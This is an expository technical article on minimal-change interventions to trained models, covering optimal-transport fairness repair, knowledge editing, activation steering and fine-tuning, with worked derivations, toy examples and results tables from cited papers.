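# Minimal-change interventions: fairness repair, knowledge editing, activation steering and targeted fine-tuning

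## What it means to change a model as little as possible

A minimal-change intervention alters one property of a trained machine-learning model while changing the rest of its behaviour as little as possible. Developers use such methods when a model mostly works but has a known fault, such as scoring one group of people lower than another, giving an outdated fact, writing in the wrong tone or failing at a narrow task. Training a new model from scratch is expensive, and the new model would also differ from the old one in many ways unrelated to the fault.

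Four families of methods are meant to avoid this. Fairness repair adjusts a model's scores, often with optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. Activation steering shifts the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. Knowledge editing changes a specific fact that a language model states, usually through a small computed change to its weights. Targeted fine-tuning continues training on a narrow dataset or reward.

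An *intervention* is any deliberate change of this kind, and the *target property* is the one thing its designer wants to change. Any other change in behaviour is a *side effect*, and harmful side effects are *collateral damage*. Each family of interventions measures the size of a change in its own units, and a change that is small in those units may still have a large effect on behaviour.

### Scores, activations and weights

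The simplest place to intervene is the final output, which leaves the model itself unchanged. In *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) take a model that predicts a job applicant's market salary from the applicant's skills and group. If the market discriminates, the predictions will reflect that. A repair adjusts each predicted salary so that the adjusted salaries have the same distribution in every group, a requirement called demographic parity.

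A language model offers more places to intervene. Its input is a text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", after which GPT reliably predicts "Seattle". To produce a longer answer, the software uses the probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

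The model passes its input through a stack of layers. At each position in the text it holds an activation, a vector of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3-8B), and every layer adds two vectors to it. One comes from the attention part, which uses the activations at this position and earlier ones, and the other comes from the feed-forward part, which uses only this position. After the last layer, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the model normalises the activation and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per token. This gives one number per token, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model's weights are the entries of all the matrices used in these steps. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every prompt, while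 each prompt produces its own activations.

Steering changes a model's activations. To make a chatbot more concise, for instance, its operator can add a steering vector, a fixed direction associated with concise answers, to the activation at one layer. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, add the vector at every position of the prompt and the answer, with a coefficient that controls its strength. Removing the vector restores the original model.

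Knowledge editing and fine-tuning both change a model's weights, but fine-tuning usually changes far more of them. Meng and colleagues' running example of knowledge editing is a change to one weight matrix that makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris. A weight change stays in effect for every later prompt, most of which have nothing to do with the Space Needle.

### The shared problem

Reaching the target property is often easy if nothing else matters. A company that pays every applicant the same salary satisfies demographic parity. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, give the counterpart for activations: if the aim is to stop any linear classifier from reading a concept off them, mapping every activation to zero does the job, and throws away all their content as well. So the methods look, among all the models with the target property, for the one nearest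 to the original:

> minimise D(new model, old model), subject to: the new model has the target property.

D is a distance only in a loose sense, since some of the candidates are not symmetric. For fine-tuning, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) treats the model closest to the original, among those that solve the new task, as minimal. It measures closeness by KL divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. The other methods specify the general form differently.

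| Work | What moves | D | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chzhen and colleagues | Scores | Average squared change in a score | Same distribution of scores in every group |
| Singh and colleagues | Activations | Average squared length of the shift | Same average activation for two classes of text |
| Meng and colleagues | One weight matrix | Squared error on the facts already stored | The matrix returns the new fact for its subject |
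| Shenfeld and colleagues | Weights | KL divergence on the new task | The model solves the task |

Some papers reverse the problem, so that the user sets a limit on side effects and the method gets as close to the target as that limit allows. *CurvDelta* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) minimises the loss on the new task while keeping the drift in the model's other outputs below a tolerance ε, and *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) treats knowledge editing in the same way. A common shortcut is to minimise the task loss plus λ times the drift, where the user picks λ. Xiao and colleagues object that λ does not translate into ε, so the user learns how far the model drifted only after training it.

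### Four distances

The choice of D can determine which repair counts as the smallest change. Suppose three applicants from one group have scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the repair must leave the group with scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. One plan raises everybody by 0.2. Another raises the lowest applicant from 0.2 to 0.8 and leaves the other two alone. The average squared change is 0.04 under the first plan and 0.12 under the second, so this measure favours the first. Counting altered scores favours the second, which changes one score instead of three. The average absolute change is 0.2 under both. If applicants need more than 0.5 to pass, each plan also changes one decision, but the first passes the applicant who scored 0.4 and the second passes the one who scored 0.2.

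**Number of changed decisions.** In *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes*, Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2024) measure the proportion of yes-or-no predictions that differ from the original model's. They want to keep this number low because a model already in use may have gone through validation and expert review, and because in insurance pricing a changed prediction can raise a customer's price. The count is easy to explain, but it ignores the size of each change. With a cutoff of 0.5, a fall in score from 0.51 to 0.49 counts the same as a fall from 0.99 to 0.01, and a rise from 0.51 to 0.99 does not count at all. The count also moves in jumps, which makes it awkward to optimise. Their method instead uses a smooth substitute, multiplying the log-odds behind each score by a factor and penalising the squared difference between that factor and 1.

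**Euclidean length** is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. It works for any vector and leads to short formulas, which probably explains much of its popularity. But it depends on how the coordinates are scaled. For example, a rectifier unit in a network outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes the weights a lot but leaves every output of the network the same. Conversely, a small change in a sensitive direction can change the output a lot.

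**Wasserstein distance.** Here D compares two whole distributions. If each is a pile of sand, with a penalty for moving a grain from one place to another, the Wasserstein distance comes from the plan that turns the first pile into the second with the smallest total penalty. In the version that Chzhen and colleagues use, the penalty is the squared distance moved. For numbers on a line, the best plan keeps everyone in order, matching lowest to lowest and highest to highest. In the toy repair, this plan raises everybody by 0.2, so the squared Wasserstein distance is 0.04. Because the distance depends only on the two distributions, it is zero when two applicants swap scores, however much the swap matters to them. Fairness repair therefore tracks each person's score, and the best common distribution is then a barycentre, the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to the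 groups' own distributions.

**KL divergence.** For an old distribution p and a new one q over the same tokens,

> KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all tokens y. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is not symmetric: it grows without limit when the new model gives almost no probability to a token the old model considered likely, while giving some probability to a previously unlikely token costs far less. KL divergence compares predictions directly, which is its great attraction for language models. It has no notion of meaning, though. If "Tacoma" and "banana" started out equally unlikely, shifting probability from "Seattle" to either one costs the same. A Wasserstein distance could tell them apart, if someone supplied a sensible cost for moving between tokens.

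### KL divergence for small changes

KL divergence looks harder to work with than a squared length, but for small changes it becomes one, with some directions counting for more than others. Let θ be the numbers under adjustment (weights, or the coordinates of an activation) and d a small change to them. A Taylor expansion gives

> log p(y; θ + d) = log p(y; θ) + d′∇log p(y; θ) + ½ d′∇²log p(y; θ) d + smaller terms.

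The symbol ∇ stands for the vector of first derivatives, ∇² for the matrix of second derivatives, and d′ is d written as a row, so that a product such as q′d means q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ and so on. KL divergence is the average of log p(y; θ) − log p(y; θ + d) over tokens drawn from the old model, so

> KL = − d′ E[∇log p] − ½ d′ E[∇²log p] d + smaller terms,

with E for that average. The first term vanishes. Since ∇log p equals ∇p divided by p, its average under p is the sum of ∇p over all tokens, which is the derivative of the total probability, and the total is always 1. What remains is

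> KL ≈ ½ d′Fd, with F = − E[∇²log p].

F is the Fisher information matrix. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) contains a compact version of this derivation. A small step in a direction where F is large changes the predictions a lot. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) uses the same matrix to define the length of a tiny step as the square root of twice the KL divergence it produces. That length depends only on the distributions, not on how they are parametrised, so rescaling the weights, as in the rectifier example, doesn't change it.

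A coin flip shows where the approximation works and where it fails. If θ is the probability of heads, F equals 1/(θ(1 − θ)). Moving θ from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a true KL divergence of 0.0204 (with natural logarithms) and an approximate one of 0.0200. Moving it the same distance from 0.01 to 0.11 gives a true divergence of 0.081 and an approximate one of 0.505, about six times too large. Whether a step is small enough depends on how fast the predictions are changing, and in a large network nobody can tell that from the length of the step.

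Ikram and colleagues point out a problem with measuring the size of a change by how much it moves the model's loss on reference data. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point, so the loss still has a slope at the old weights and the first-order term does not vanish. Comparing the new predictions with the old ones removes this term, whether or not the old model was at a minimum of the loss. The resulting matrix is often called the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix in this literature, and for softmax predictions and KL divergence it is again the Fisher information.

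### The cheapest change that reaches a target

Once the distance is quadratic, the shared problem has an exact answer. Let d be the change, and let q be the vector whose entries give the effect of each coordinate of d on the target property. To first order the property then changes by q′d. Let r be the change required and G the matrix that sets the cost. The problem is

> minimise ½ d′Gd subject to q′d = r.

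Suppose that G is symmetric and every nonzero step has a positive cost. With a Lagrange multiplier ν for the condition, the quantity to make stationary is ½ d′Gd − ν(q′d − r). Setting its derivative to zero gives Gd = νq, hence d = νG⁻¹q. Substituting that into q′d = r gives ν = r / (q′G⁻¹q), and so

> d = r G⁻¹q / (q′G⁻¹q).

To see that d is the minimum, note that any other change that meets the condition can be written as d + e, where q′e = 0. Then ½(d + e)′G(d + e) equals ½d′Gd + e′Gd + ½e′Ge. The middle term equals νq′e, which is zero, and the last is positive unless e is zero. The minimum value is r² / (2q′G⁻¹q), so doubling the required change in the target quadruples it.

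For an example with two coordinates, let q = (1, 1), so that both coordinates push the target equally, and let r = 1. If G is the identity matrix, the formula minimizes half the squared Euclidean length of d and gives d = (0.5, 0.5). If G is instead diagonal with entries 1 and 9, moving the second coordinate disturbs the predictions nine times as much as moving the first. Then G⁻¹q = (1, 1/9) and q′G⁻¹q = 10/9, so d = (0.9, 0.1).

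| Move | Euclidean length | Cost when G = diag(1, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 1.25 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.91 | 0.45 |

Both moves reach the target, but the shorter one has nearly three times the squared length under G. If we measure the second coordinate in units a third as large, squared length under G becomes ordinary squared length, and (0.9, 0.1) becomes the shortest move. Choosing G therefore amounts to choosing the units in which the change is kept small.

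*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves this result for steering, using a G computed from the Fisher information of the model's next-token predictions. In real networks, some directions usually produce no change to second order, so G has no inverse. The paper instead uses a pseudoinverse, which inverts G only where that is possible, and in practice adds a multiple of the identity matrix to G before solving. This makes the computation stable but moves the answer towards the Euclidean one. In the example, adding the identity matrix itself gives roughly (0.83, 0.17), a change of 0.47 as measured by the original G. G and q also describe the model only near the starting point, so for larger changes the method takes several steps and recomputes both along the way.

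The formula also solves the reversed problem. If the size of the move under this G can be at most 0.45, the largest possible change in the target is 1, and the same move (0.9, 0.1) achieves it.

### What counts as untargeted, and how to look for it

A definition of minimal change must also specify which behaviour should stay the same. The narrowest definitions cover a single prediction. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) considers prompts with two competing answer tokens and defines a faithful intervention as one that affects only those tokens. Definitions can conflict even for a single prediction. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) use the prompt "He is my" and a change from male to female. Ideally, the probability of "father" moves to "mother", and the probability of "friend" does not change. Suppose the model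 starts with 0.4 for "father", 0.1 for "mother", 0.3 for "friend" and 0.2 for "boss", and ends with 0.05, 0.15, 0.48 and 0.32. Wang and colleagues measure off-target distortion by dropping the tokens that carry the concept and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. By that measure there is no distortion, since "friend" and "boss" are at 0.6 and 0.4 both before and after. Park and colleagues also want the combined probability of "father" and "mother" to stay constant, but it has dropped from 0.5 to 0.2.

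Wider definitions also cover the model's behaviour on other prompts. In knowledge editing, specificity is how far the edited model keeps its old answers on nearby facts that should not change; Meng and colleagues test it with an unrelated fact for each edit. Ong and colleagues distinguish a steering vector's self-effect, on the behaviour it targets, from its cross-effects, on every other behaviour. In fine-tuning, the usual worry is forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. Some changes are hard to classify. For example, if an edit places the Space Needle in Paris and the model then also places it in France, the second change arguably follows from the edit.

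The easiest way to look for side effects is to compare the new model's predictions with the old model's on a collection of inputs, called a *reference set*. The inputs need no correct answers, because the old model's predictions are the standard. Xiao and colleagues use 256 samples of web text, measure drift on them by KL divergence, and build their G from the same samples. Because the samples serve both purposes, the choice of texts matters a great deal. *Moir* (2026) points out that, for a group of knowledge editors, choosing the texts to preserve means choosing the metric. Suppose one collection of texts gives G = diag(1, 9) and another gives diag(9, 1). The move that minimises drift on the second collection is (0.1, 0.9), which produces a drift of 3.65 on texts like the first, about eight times the minimum of 0.45. A method that minimises drift on its reference set will do well there,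 so a good result is weak evidence about its effects on inputs unlike those in the set.

*Fixed benchmarks* are standard tests with known answers. Shenfeld and colleagues use six of them as proxies for a language model's earlier skills, including MMLU (knowledge across academic subjects), IFEval (following instructions) and HumanEval (programming). Benchmarks make different papers comparable, and a falling score is clearly bad. A steady score is harder to interpret, because a model can lose some correct answers and gain as many others. Some tests score only the first token of the answer, so they miss differences in how models go on to explain or hedge. Others use teacher forcing, in which the evaluator feeds in the correct answer so far at each step, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

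A fixed list can also cover behaviours instead of skills. Ong and colleagues have a second language model rate free-form answers on 67 behaviours, using six sets of prompts that range from ambiguous requests to borderline harmful ones. They vary the prompts because a side effect can show up only when a prompt gives the behaviour a chance to appear. The ratings still cover only the behaviours that somebody thought to list.

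*Open-ended comparison* tries to find unexpected side effects of an intervention. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) group prompts by topic and collect the model's free-form answers to each prompt before and after the intervention. For each group, a language model reads about twenty pairs of answers and writes one hypothesis about how the two models differ. Another language model then scores how well each answer to a set of held-out prompts fits the hypothesis, without being told which model produced the answer. They keep a hypothesis only if the scores separate the two models in a statistical test, corrected for the number of hypotheses tried.

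That guards well against reporting differences that don't exist, but much less well against missing real ones. The search covers only the prompts someone supplied, and it can find only differences that a language model can describe after reading a few answers. If the changed model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand replies, a sample of twenty replies will almost never include it.

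## Repairing unfair scores with optimal transport

Demographic parity requires the groups' pass rates to match at every possible cutoff. Equal average scores or equal pass rates at today's cutoff are not enough. When parity holds, whoever uses the scores can move the cutoff later without making the pass rates unequal. A common measure of the remaining unfairness is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest difference between two groups' pass rates over all cutoffs.

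Many repairs achieve parity. Chzhen and colleagues proved that the one with the smallest average squared change in score moves every group onto the barycentre of the groups' score distributions, with each group weighted by its size.

### Why the barycentre is the cheapest target

Let f(x, s) be the original score of a person with features x in group s, p_s that group's share of the population, and μ_s the distribution of original scores in the group. Take any fair score g. Because g is fair, it has the same distribution ν in every group. Within group s, replacing f by g turns μ_s into ν, and no way of doing that costs less than the squared Wasserstein distance, which is the lowest cost by definition. So

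> E[(f − g)² in group s] ≥ W²(μ_s, ν).

Weighting each group by its share and adding up gives

> E(f − g)² ≥ Σ p_s W²(μ_s, ν) ≥ Σ p_s W²(μ_s, ν*),

where ν* is the barycentre, which minimises this sum by definition. No fair score can cost less than the right-hand side.

We can construct a fair score that attains this lower bound by moving each group's score distribution μ_s onto ν* with its optimal transport plan. The transport cost for group s is then W²(μ_s, ν*), so the total equals the lower bound. The new score is fair because every group ends up with the distribution ν*.

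For single numbers the plan has a simple formula. Let F_s(t) be the share of group s that scores at or below t, and Q_s(u) the score at rank u, so that Q_s(0.5) is the group's median. Because the cheapest plan keeps everyone in order, W²(μ_s, ν) is the average of (Q_s(u) − Q_ν(u))² over all ranks u between 0 and 1. The best target can therefore be found one rank at a time. At rank u, the number m that minimises Σ p_s (Q_s(u) − m)² is the weighted mean of the groups' scores at that rank. These means never fall as u rises, so together they describe a real distribution, the barycentre. The repaired score is

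> g(x, s) = Σ_r p_r Q_r( F_s( f(x, s) ) ),

with the sum running over all groups r. In words: find the person's rank within their own group, look up the score at that rank in every group, and average those scores by group size. With two groups, the minimum cost works out as p₁p₂W²(μ₁, μ₂).

If f is the true expected outcome given a person's features and group, the fair score closest to f is also the most accurate fair score, because the expected squared error of any score g against the outcome is f's own error plus E(f − g)². This holds only approximately in practice, since a trained model only estimates the true expectation.

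### An example with six applicants

Suppose groups A and B are equally large, with three applicants each.

| Rank in group | A before | B before | Both after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Highest | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Moving both groups to the barycentre changes the scores in each group by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so the mean squared change across all six people is 0.02. Moving only A, onto B, would change A's scores by 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, for a mean squared change of 0.04. Using the barycentre halves the mean squared change but alters six people's scores instead of three.

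How much each group's scores change depends on the groups' sizes. If A makes up only a tenth of the population, the repaired scores are 0.38, 0.58 and 0.96. Applicants in A now gain 0.18, 0.18 and 0.36, while those in B lose 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04. The mean squared change drops to 0.0072, but almost all the movement is in the smaller group's scores. That group gains here, whereas a small group that scored higher than the rest would lose nearly the whole difference. Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2017) warn in *Matching Code and Law* that a generally disadvantaged group that does unusually well in one setting loses part of its advantage this way, so they advise looking at how the groups perform before choosing how much to repair.

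### What the repair preserves

The repair preserves the order of scores within each group. Zehlike and colleagues prove this for single scores, and also that among all exact repairs, the barycentre least distorts the differences between members of the same group, again in squared terms. The order between groups can change. In the example, two applicants start with 0.4, and the repair gives 0.5 to the one in A and 0.3 to the one in B. Choosing a different target doesn't avoid this problem. Zehlike and colleagues point out that when groups have different score distributions, a repair can typically achieve parity, treat similar scores similarly and keep a consistent order across groups only if it gives everyone the same score.

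The overall average also stays the same, at 0.53 in the example, because the barycentre's mean is the weighted mean of the groups' means. A company that repairs its salaries this way pays the same total as before.

The repair preserves calibration across the whole population but not within each group. A score is calibrated if, among people who score 0.5, the outcome occurs half the time. Suppose the six original scores are correct probabilities of repaying a loan. After the repair, 0.5 belongs to an applicant from A whose true probability is 0.4 and to one from B whose true probability is 0.6. Their average probability is still 0.5. Repaired scores are right on average whenever the original scores are correct, because each one is the population-weighted average of the original scores at that rank. Within each group, the repaired score is off by exactly the amount the repair changed it. A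 lender who knows an applicant's group and cares about losses therefore has a reason to undo the repair.

Equal pass rates don't bring equal error rates either. If the lender approves everyone with a repaired score of at least 0.5, two of the three applicants in each group get a loan. Group A has 1.8 expected defaulters, of whom the lender approves 1.0, and group B has 1.0, of whom it approves 0.4. That is 56% of A's expected defaulters and 40% of B's. Parity between two groups also doesn't guarantee parity between subgroups, such as the women in each group. The theorem allows a designer to treat every combination of traits as its own group, but the groups then get small and their distributions become hard to estimate.

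### Using the formula on real data

The formula requires each person's group when the model makes its prediction, because the rank F_s depends on it. The proof also assumes that each group's scores have a density, which rules out ties. Chzhen and colleagues break ties by adding a tiny random number to each score, on the order of 0.00001. To repair a finished model, they estimate the ranks from a sample of people whose groups are known, and they don't need those people's outcomes.

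Their fairness guarantee holds for any model and any population. If the smaller of two groups contributes N people to that sample, the expected Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance after repair is at most 6/√(N + 1). The bound is 0.06 for 10,000 people and 0.19 for 1,000, so the guarantee is weak for small groups. A separate result bounds the distance to the ideal fair score, but it requires an accurate original model and makes stronger assumptions about the score densities.

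In tests on five datasets (crime rates, law students, young workers' grades, Portuguese pupils and university students), the repair came much closer to parity than the guarantee requires. With random forests as the original models, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance fell from 0.10–0.55 to 0.01–0.08. Mean squared error rose by 14% on the university data and 65% on the crime data. The repair left about 53% less unfairness on average than an earlier fair-regression method applied to the same forests, but had about 12% more error.

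Those error figures are hard to interpret as collateral damage because they compare predictions with recorded outcomes. If someone adopts a repair because the records reflect discrimination, it is supposed to move predictions away from those records. The figures would also include any real loss of accuracy, and the tests can't separate that loss from the intended change.

### Repairing the data instead of the predictions

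Another option is to repair a model's input features. del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, consider a company that cannot or will not change how it builds its model. If the repaired features have the same distribution in both groups, then so does the output of any classifier that uses only those features. The same repair therefore works for classifiers built later. However, the repair must also change features that hardly affect the prediction in question.

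The case for the barycentre is weaker here. del Barrio and colleagues show that if a person's chance of success changes by at most K for each unit of distance between feature vectors, the repair raises the lowest achievable error rate by at most 2√2 · K · √(Σ p_s W²(μ_s, ν)). The barycentre minimises this upper bound, but not necessarily the error itself. The distance is Euclidean, so it also depends on the units of the features, here years of age and dollars of capital gains.

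With several features there is no single ranking to preserve, so a computer finds the matching between the two groups that requires the least total change. If the groups have different sizes, this matching divides some people's weight between several partners. The repair can then move each person to the average of their partners' positions, or replace them with weighted copies, one at each partner's position. Only the copies give the two groups exactly the same distribution of features. If the groups are the same size and everyone has equal weight, each person has one partner and both methods give the same result, as in the six-applicant example.

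del Barrio and colleagues tried these on the Adult Income data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained two classifiers on five numerical features, then repaired 2,500 test cases with respect to gender. The ratio in the table is the share of women predicted to earn more than $50,000, divided by the share of men. A ratio below 0.8 fails the "80% rule", a US guideline for spotting discrimination in hiring.

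| Repair | Logistic regression: error | Ratio | Random forest: error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.206 | 0.50 | 0.168 | 0.48 |
| Averaged destinations | 0.218 | 0.94 | 0.227 | 1.10 |
| Weighted copies | 0.208 | 1.00 | 0.205 | 1.00 |
| Each feature separately | 0.213 | 0.94 | 0.215 | 1.09 |

The ratios are perfect by construction, because the repair computed the matching from the test cases themselves. Weighted copies moved the data by the same distance for both classifiers, but raised the error of the logistic regression by about a tenth of a percentage point and that of the random forest by almost four points. The distance the inputs moved was therefore a poor predictor of the added error, which depended on the classifier.

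### Repairing part of the way

Full repair may reduce accuracy more than a user will accept. *Geometric repair* moves everyone a fraction λ of the way to their fully repaired position. *Random repair* independently repairs each person fully with probability λ and otherwise leaves them unchanged.

del Barrio and colleagues introduced random repair because it limits how well anything can tell the groups apart. With probability λ, a member of either group lands in the same common distribution. The probabilities of any event, such as passing some classifier, therefore differ between the groups by at most 1 − λ. At λ = 0.9, no classifier working on the repaired data can have pass rates more than ten percentage points apart.

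Geometric repair of a single score shrinks the gap between the groups at every rank to 1 − λ times its original size, but it doesn't limit the gap in pass rates in the same way. Suppose one group's scores are spread evenly between 2 and 3 and the other's between −3 and −2. If the groups are the same size and λ = 0.8, repair moves the first group's scores to between 0 and 1 and the second's to between −1 and 0. The gap at each rank falls from 5 to 1, but a cutoff at zero still passes everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

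Geometric repair keeps the order within each group and treats identical people identically, whereas under random repair someone can overtake a slightly stronger member of the same group by luck. Geometric repair also changes scores less in squared terms. Moving everyone a fraction λ of the way produces λ² times the squared change of full repair, compared with an average of λ times for random repair. At λ = 0.5 in the six-applicant example, the squared change is 0.005 for geometric repair and 0.01 for random repair.

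On the Adult data, the smallest λ that met the 80% rule with 95% confidence for logistic regression was 0.3 with random repair and 0.55 with geometric repair. By the formulas above, both moved the data by about 30% of the mean squared distance of a full repair, but random repair had the lower error, at 0.207 against 0.214. For the random forest, λ was 0.5 under both, so random repair moved the data about twice as far in squared terms. Its error was still lower, at 0.193 against 0.208. This is one dataset with one split into training and test cases, but a smaller squared distance did not lead to a lower error for either model.

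Zehlike and colleagues treat the choice of λ as a moral and legal question. Setting λ to zero corresponds to the view that the scores reflect real differences, and setting it to one corresponds to the view that any gap between groups comes from bias. Their method lets users choose a different λ for each group.

### Repair when group labels are missing

A person's group is often unknown. US rules, for example, generally bar lenders from asking applicants about race or sex. In *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants*, Zhou and Mareček (2023) construct a repair that applies the same map to everyone. It needs the feature's distribution within each group in the wider population, perhaps from a census, and assumes that the data are an unbiased sample of that population.

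The map is random. Of the people with value i, it sends a share k(j | i) to value j. The repaired groups then differ at j by

> Σ_i [ P(i | A) − P(i | B) ] k(j | i),

where P(i | A) is the share of group A with value i. Parity requires this to be zero for every j. Zhou and Mareček add that condition to the usual transport problem and find the cheapest map that satisfies it. In a partial version, the difference at each j may be as large as some chosen tolerance, and the groups' probabilities of any event then differ by at most half the sum of the tolerances.

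A solution always exists, because a map that ignores the input satisfies the condition, but the best solution may come close to ignoring the input too. In one of the paper's examples, there are two possible values, and a third of one group and two thirds of the other have the lower one. The blind map that equalises the groups sends everybody to either value with probability one half. This achieves perfect parity, but the new value contains no information about the old one. With only two values, this loss is unavoidable, because any fair blind map has to treat both the same. With more values, the map may preserve some information, but it still doesn't guarantee that a stronger applicant stays ahead of a weaker one in the same group.

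Because population figures were unavailable, the paper's experiments compute the group distributions from the same data they repair. They therefore don't show how much parity worsens when outside statistics don't match the sample. The paper also recommends a small nonzero tolerance, because exact parity can make the computation unstable.

A repair may also need to cover people who arrive after it has been computed. The rank formula for single scores applies to newcomers directly, but a matching between feature vectors covers only the people already matched. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) addresses this with a function that approximates the repaired values for new samples. Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, compute a plan from a small labelled sample and apply it to a large archive. For each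 feature, they estimate each group's distribution on a grid of values and find the transport plan from each grid to the barycentre. They assign a new value at random to one of its two neighbouring grid points, with the nearer one more likely, and then move it to a destination drawn from the plan.

They repair the data separately within each level of an attribute they consider legitimate, such as having a college education. This removes pay differences between groups among people with the same education, but keeps any gap that arises because one group has fewer graduates. They measure the remaining difference by the KL divergence between the groups, averaged over both directions and over education levels.

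In simulations with 500 labelled cases and an archive of 5,000, the divergence in the archive fell from 6.3 to 0.39 for one feature and from 6.4 to 0.44 for the other. On the Adult data, with 10,000 labelled cases and 35,222 in the archive, it fell from 1.31 to 0.37 for weekly working hours but only from 0.55 to 0.31 for age. The paper suggests that the labelled cases may not have represented the archive well. The method also needs to know or estimate the group of everyone in the archive, so using a small sample reduces computation more than labelling. Because the method repairs each feature separately, it can leave differences in how features combine. The feature-by-feature repair in the earlier Adult table also missed exact parity.

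### Counterfactual fairness

Predictions can satisfy parity between groups and still be unfair to individuals. A prediction for a person is counterfactually fair if it would have the same distribution had that person belonged to another group. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, use the example of a student whose underlying ability doesn't depend on gender. Gender, ability and chance events such as stress all influence the student's coursework. To imagine the student with another gender, they hold ability fixed and draw the chance events again.

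Under this causal model, they prove that counterfactual fairness is the same as demographic parity among people of equal ability. The barycentre formula therefore still applies, except that each student is ranked among those of the same gender and ability, and the repaired score is the average of the groups' scores at that rank and ability. Partial repair also still applies. If unfairness is defined as the squared cost of full repair, and the user allows a fraction α of it to remain, the lowest-cost solution is geometric repair, which moves every score 1 − √α of the way to its fully repaired value. For example, allowing a quarter of the unfairness to remain means moving every score halfway, at a quarter of the cost of full repair.

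Because ability is continuous, Generali Lince and colleagues sort people into intervals of similar ability. Narrower intervals group people whose abilities are closer but contain fewer people. With the best width, the bound on remaining unfairness shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), where n is the sample size, so a tenfold reduction takes about a thousand times as much data. They also prove that no method can estimate the ideal fair score at a faster rate under the same assumptions.

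In a synthetic test, higher ability raised the observed feature in one group and lowered it in the other. Parity between whole groups matches high values in one group with high values in the other, but counterfactual fairness requires matching high values with low ones. The ordinary barycentre repair removed the gap between the groups but left 25% of the counterfactual unfairness. The conditional repair removed both, with 18% more error than the ordinary repair.

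Another experiment used data on more than 21,000 students to predict first-year grades at US law schools from race, admission test scores and college grades. It estimated ability in two ways, with an explicit causal model and with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns hidden variables from data. All figures are relative to those of the unrepaired model, which are set to 1.

| Ability estimate | Method | Error | Counterfactual unfairness | Gap between whole groups |
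|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Predict from ability alone | 1.086 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Causal model | Parity between whole groups | 1.052 | 0.088 | 0.0046 |
| Causal model | Parity at each ability level | 1.054 | 0.0091 | 0.0015 |
| Autoencoder | Predict from ability alone | 1.003 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Autoencoder | Parity between whole groups | 1.024 | 16.6 | 0.0068 |
| Autoencoder | Parity at each ability level | 1.002 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

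With the causal model, the conditional repair leaves about a tenth as much counterfactual unfairness as ordinary parity, for nearly the same error. With the autoencoder, ordinary parity multiplies counterfactual unfairness by more than sixteen, and the conditional repair leaves 77% of the gap between Black and White students. This is probably because the autoencoder's estimate of ability differs between the two groups, while the theory assumes it is the same for both. Closing the overall gap then drives apart the scores of students with the same estimated ability, and equalizing scores only among such students keeps most of the gap. The optimal transport is the same in both halves of the table, so the choice between them depends on which estimate of ability one believes.

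## Whose decisions change when a model is made fair

The repairs so far keep changes to scores small. But a loan applicant mostly cares whether they are approved, which is a reason to count changed decisions instead. The six applicants in the barycentre example have scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in group A and 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 in group B. With a pass mark of 0.45, one applicant in A passes and two in B pass. Changing one decision is enough to equalise the pass rates, and any one of four changes would do it.

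A decision is right if the lender approves someone who repays or rejects someone who defaults. If the scores are correct probabilities of repaying, we should expect 4.2 of the six original decisions to be right.

| Single change | Approved in each group afterwards | Expected right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Approve A's 0.2 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Approve A's 0.4 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Reject B's 0.6 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Reject B's 1.0 | 1 | 3.2 |

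All four rows have the same number of changes. Accuracy rules out two of them and leaves a tie between approving one more person in A and rejecting one more in B. Four people get loans in the first case and two in the second, so somebody has to choose. The barycentre repair breaks the tie rather arbitrarily. It gives both groups scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, so a pass mark of 0.45 approves A's middle applicant and a pass mark of 0.55 rejects B's, although the original decisions are the same at both marks.

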